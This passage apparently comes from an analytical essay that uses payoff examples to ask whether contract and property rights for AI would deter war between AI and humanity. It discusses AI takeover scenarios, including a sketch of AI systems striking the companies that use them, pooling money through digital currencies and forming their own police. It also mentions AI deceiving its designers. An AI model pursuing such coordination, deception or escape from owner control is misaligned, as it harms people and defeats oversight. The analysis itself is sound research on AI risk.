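| **AI stays peaceful, no trade** | 50 | 0 |
| **AI stays peaceful, with trade** | 90 | 0 |
| **AI attacks** | 80 | 20 |

Without trade, the AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. Now suppose trade brings each side 4 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 40 in total, which raises the value of mutual peace to 90. Neither side then wants to attack a peaceful partner. If the discount factor were below about 0.87, trade would be worth less than 30, and each side would again prefer to attack.

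Trade does not change the payoffs in the last column, so a side that expects the other to attack still does best by attacking. Contract rights can therefore make peace an equilibrium, but both sides may still fight out of fear.

Patience makes peace more likely in this example because war destroys the future gains from trade. In Saklakov's example, patience encourages a takeover because the agent gives up nothing permanent by removing human control. Which example fits better depends on how much an AI needs from people and whether it could take those things by force.

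Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful for longer than many assume, even if AI becomes better at every task. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade when they differ in what they must give up to produce something. Suppose an AI can complete either 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, and a person can complete either one design or one repair. The AI gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the AI gives the person 5 designs for each repair.

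However, comparative advantage does not ensure that people earn enough to live on, or that their work is worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. If the AI could run machines that did the repairs using less land and energy, trade would no longer protect people.

People have a similar temptation, since in the earlier example they could gain 25 by seizing the property of agents who held 30. They would refrain if future trade with those agents were worth more than 25. But if they could seize the property and force the agents to keep working, they would lose little of what trade gave them. Peace through trade is therefore most secure when neither side can force the other to work after defeating it.

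Property can also give an agent something to lose. Suppose an agent with no property has a 10 per cent chance of winning 100, and an attack would cost it 5, so its expected gain from attacking is 5. If people gave it 6 that it would lose by attacking, and its chance of winning stayed the same, it would prefer to keep the 6. But if it spent the 6 on computers that raised its chance to 20 per cent, its expected gain from attacking would rise to 15, and the gift would have made war more likely. Safe property would be something the agent values but cannot easily turn into power.

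Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, also favours a contract between people and AI. She argues that forcing human values on AI encourages it to deceive its designers, while a mutually beneficial agreement gives it a reason to cooperate. Such an agreement could reduce the AI's incentive to hide information, but it can still fail when power shifts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay about rival states, makes the general point that a negotiated agreement lasts only if the parties would lose a lot by breaking it. Under contract rights, an AI that broke an agreement would mainly lose future trade, and that loss shrinks as the AI learns to do without people.

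### Who the parties would be

These arguments mostly treat AI as one party and humanity as another. A reader of the forum post *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that neither side is likely to be so united. Goldstein answers that his argument requires only one AI, or a group acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. He describes how such a group might form, with AI systems first striking against the companies that use them, then pooling money through digital currencies, and later setting up their own police forces and taxes.

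Without that kind of cooperation, each agent's chance of winning would be much smaller, because it could face people and other AIs together. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with varied designs, which might make it harder for them to coordinate against people. This could also make it harder for them to understand one another, and so increase the risk of war between them. He also considers giving AI systems rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries instead of with each other.

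Alliances that each include both people and AIs could then fight each other. Whether they do would depend on how closely each alliance's power matches its resources, and a war with people on one side and AIs on the other might never happen.

AI agents cannot currently own property under the law. They can still control resources, for example when a company lets an agent spend money from an account or run programs on rented computers. The company can normally withdraw that permission, and it owns any profit. When two such agents compete, the parties to the dispute are their owners, who can make contracts and take each other to court, so the models' assumption that nobody can enforce a promise fits poorly. It would fit much better if an agent gained control of money and computers that its owner could not take back.
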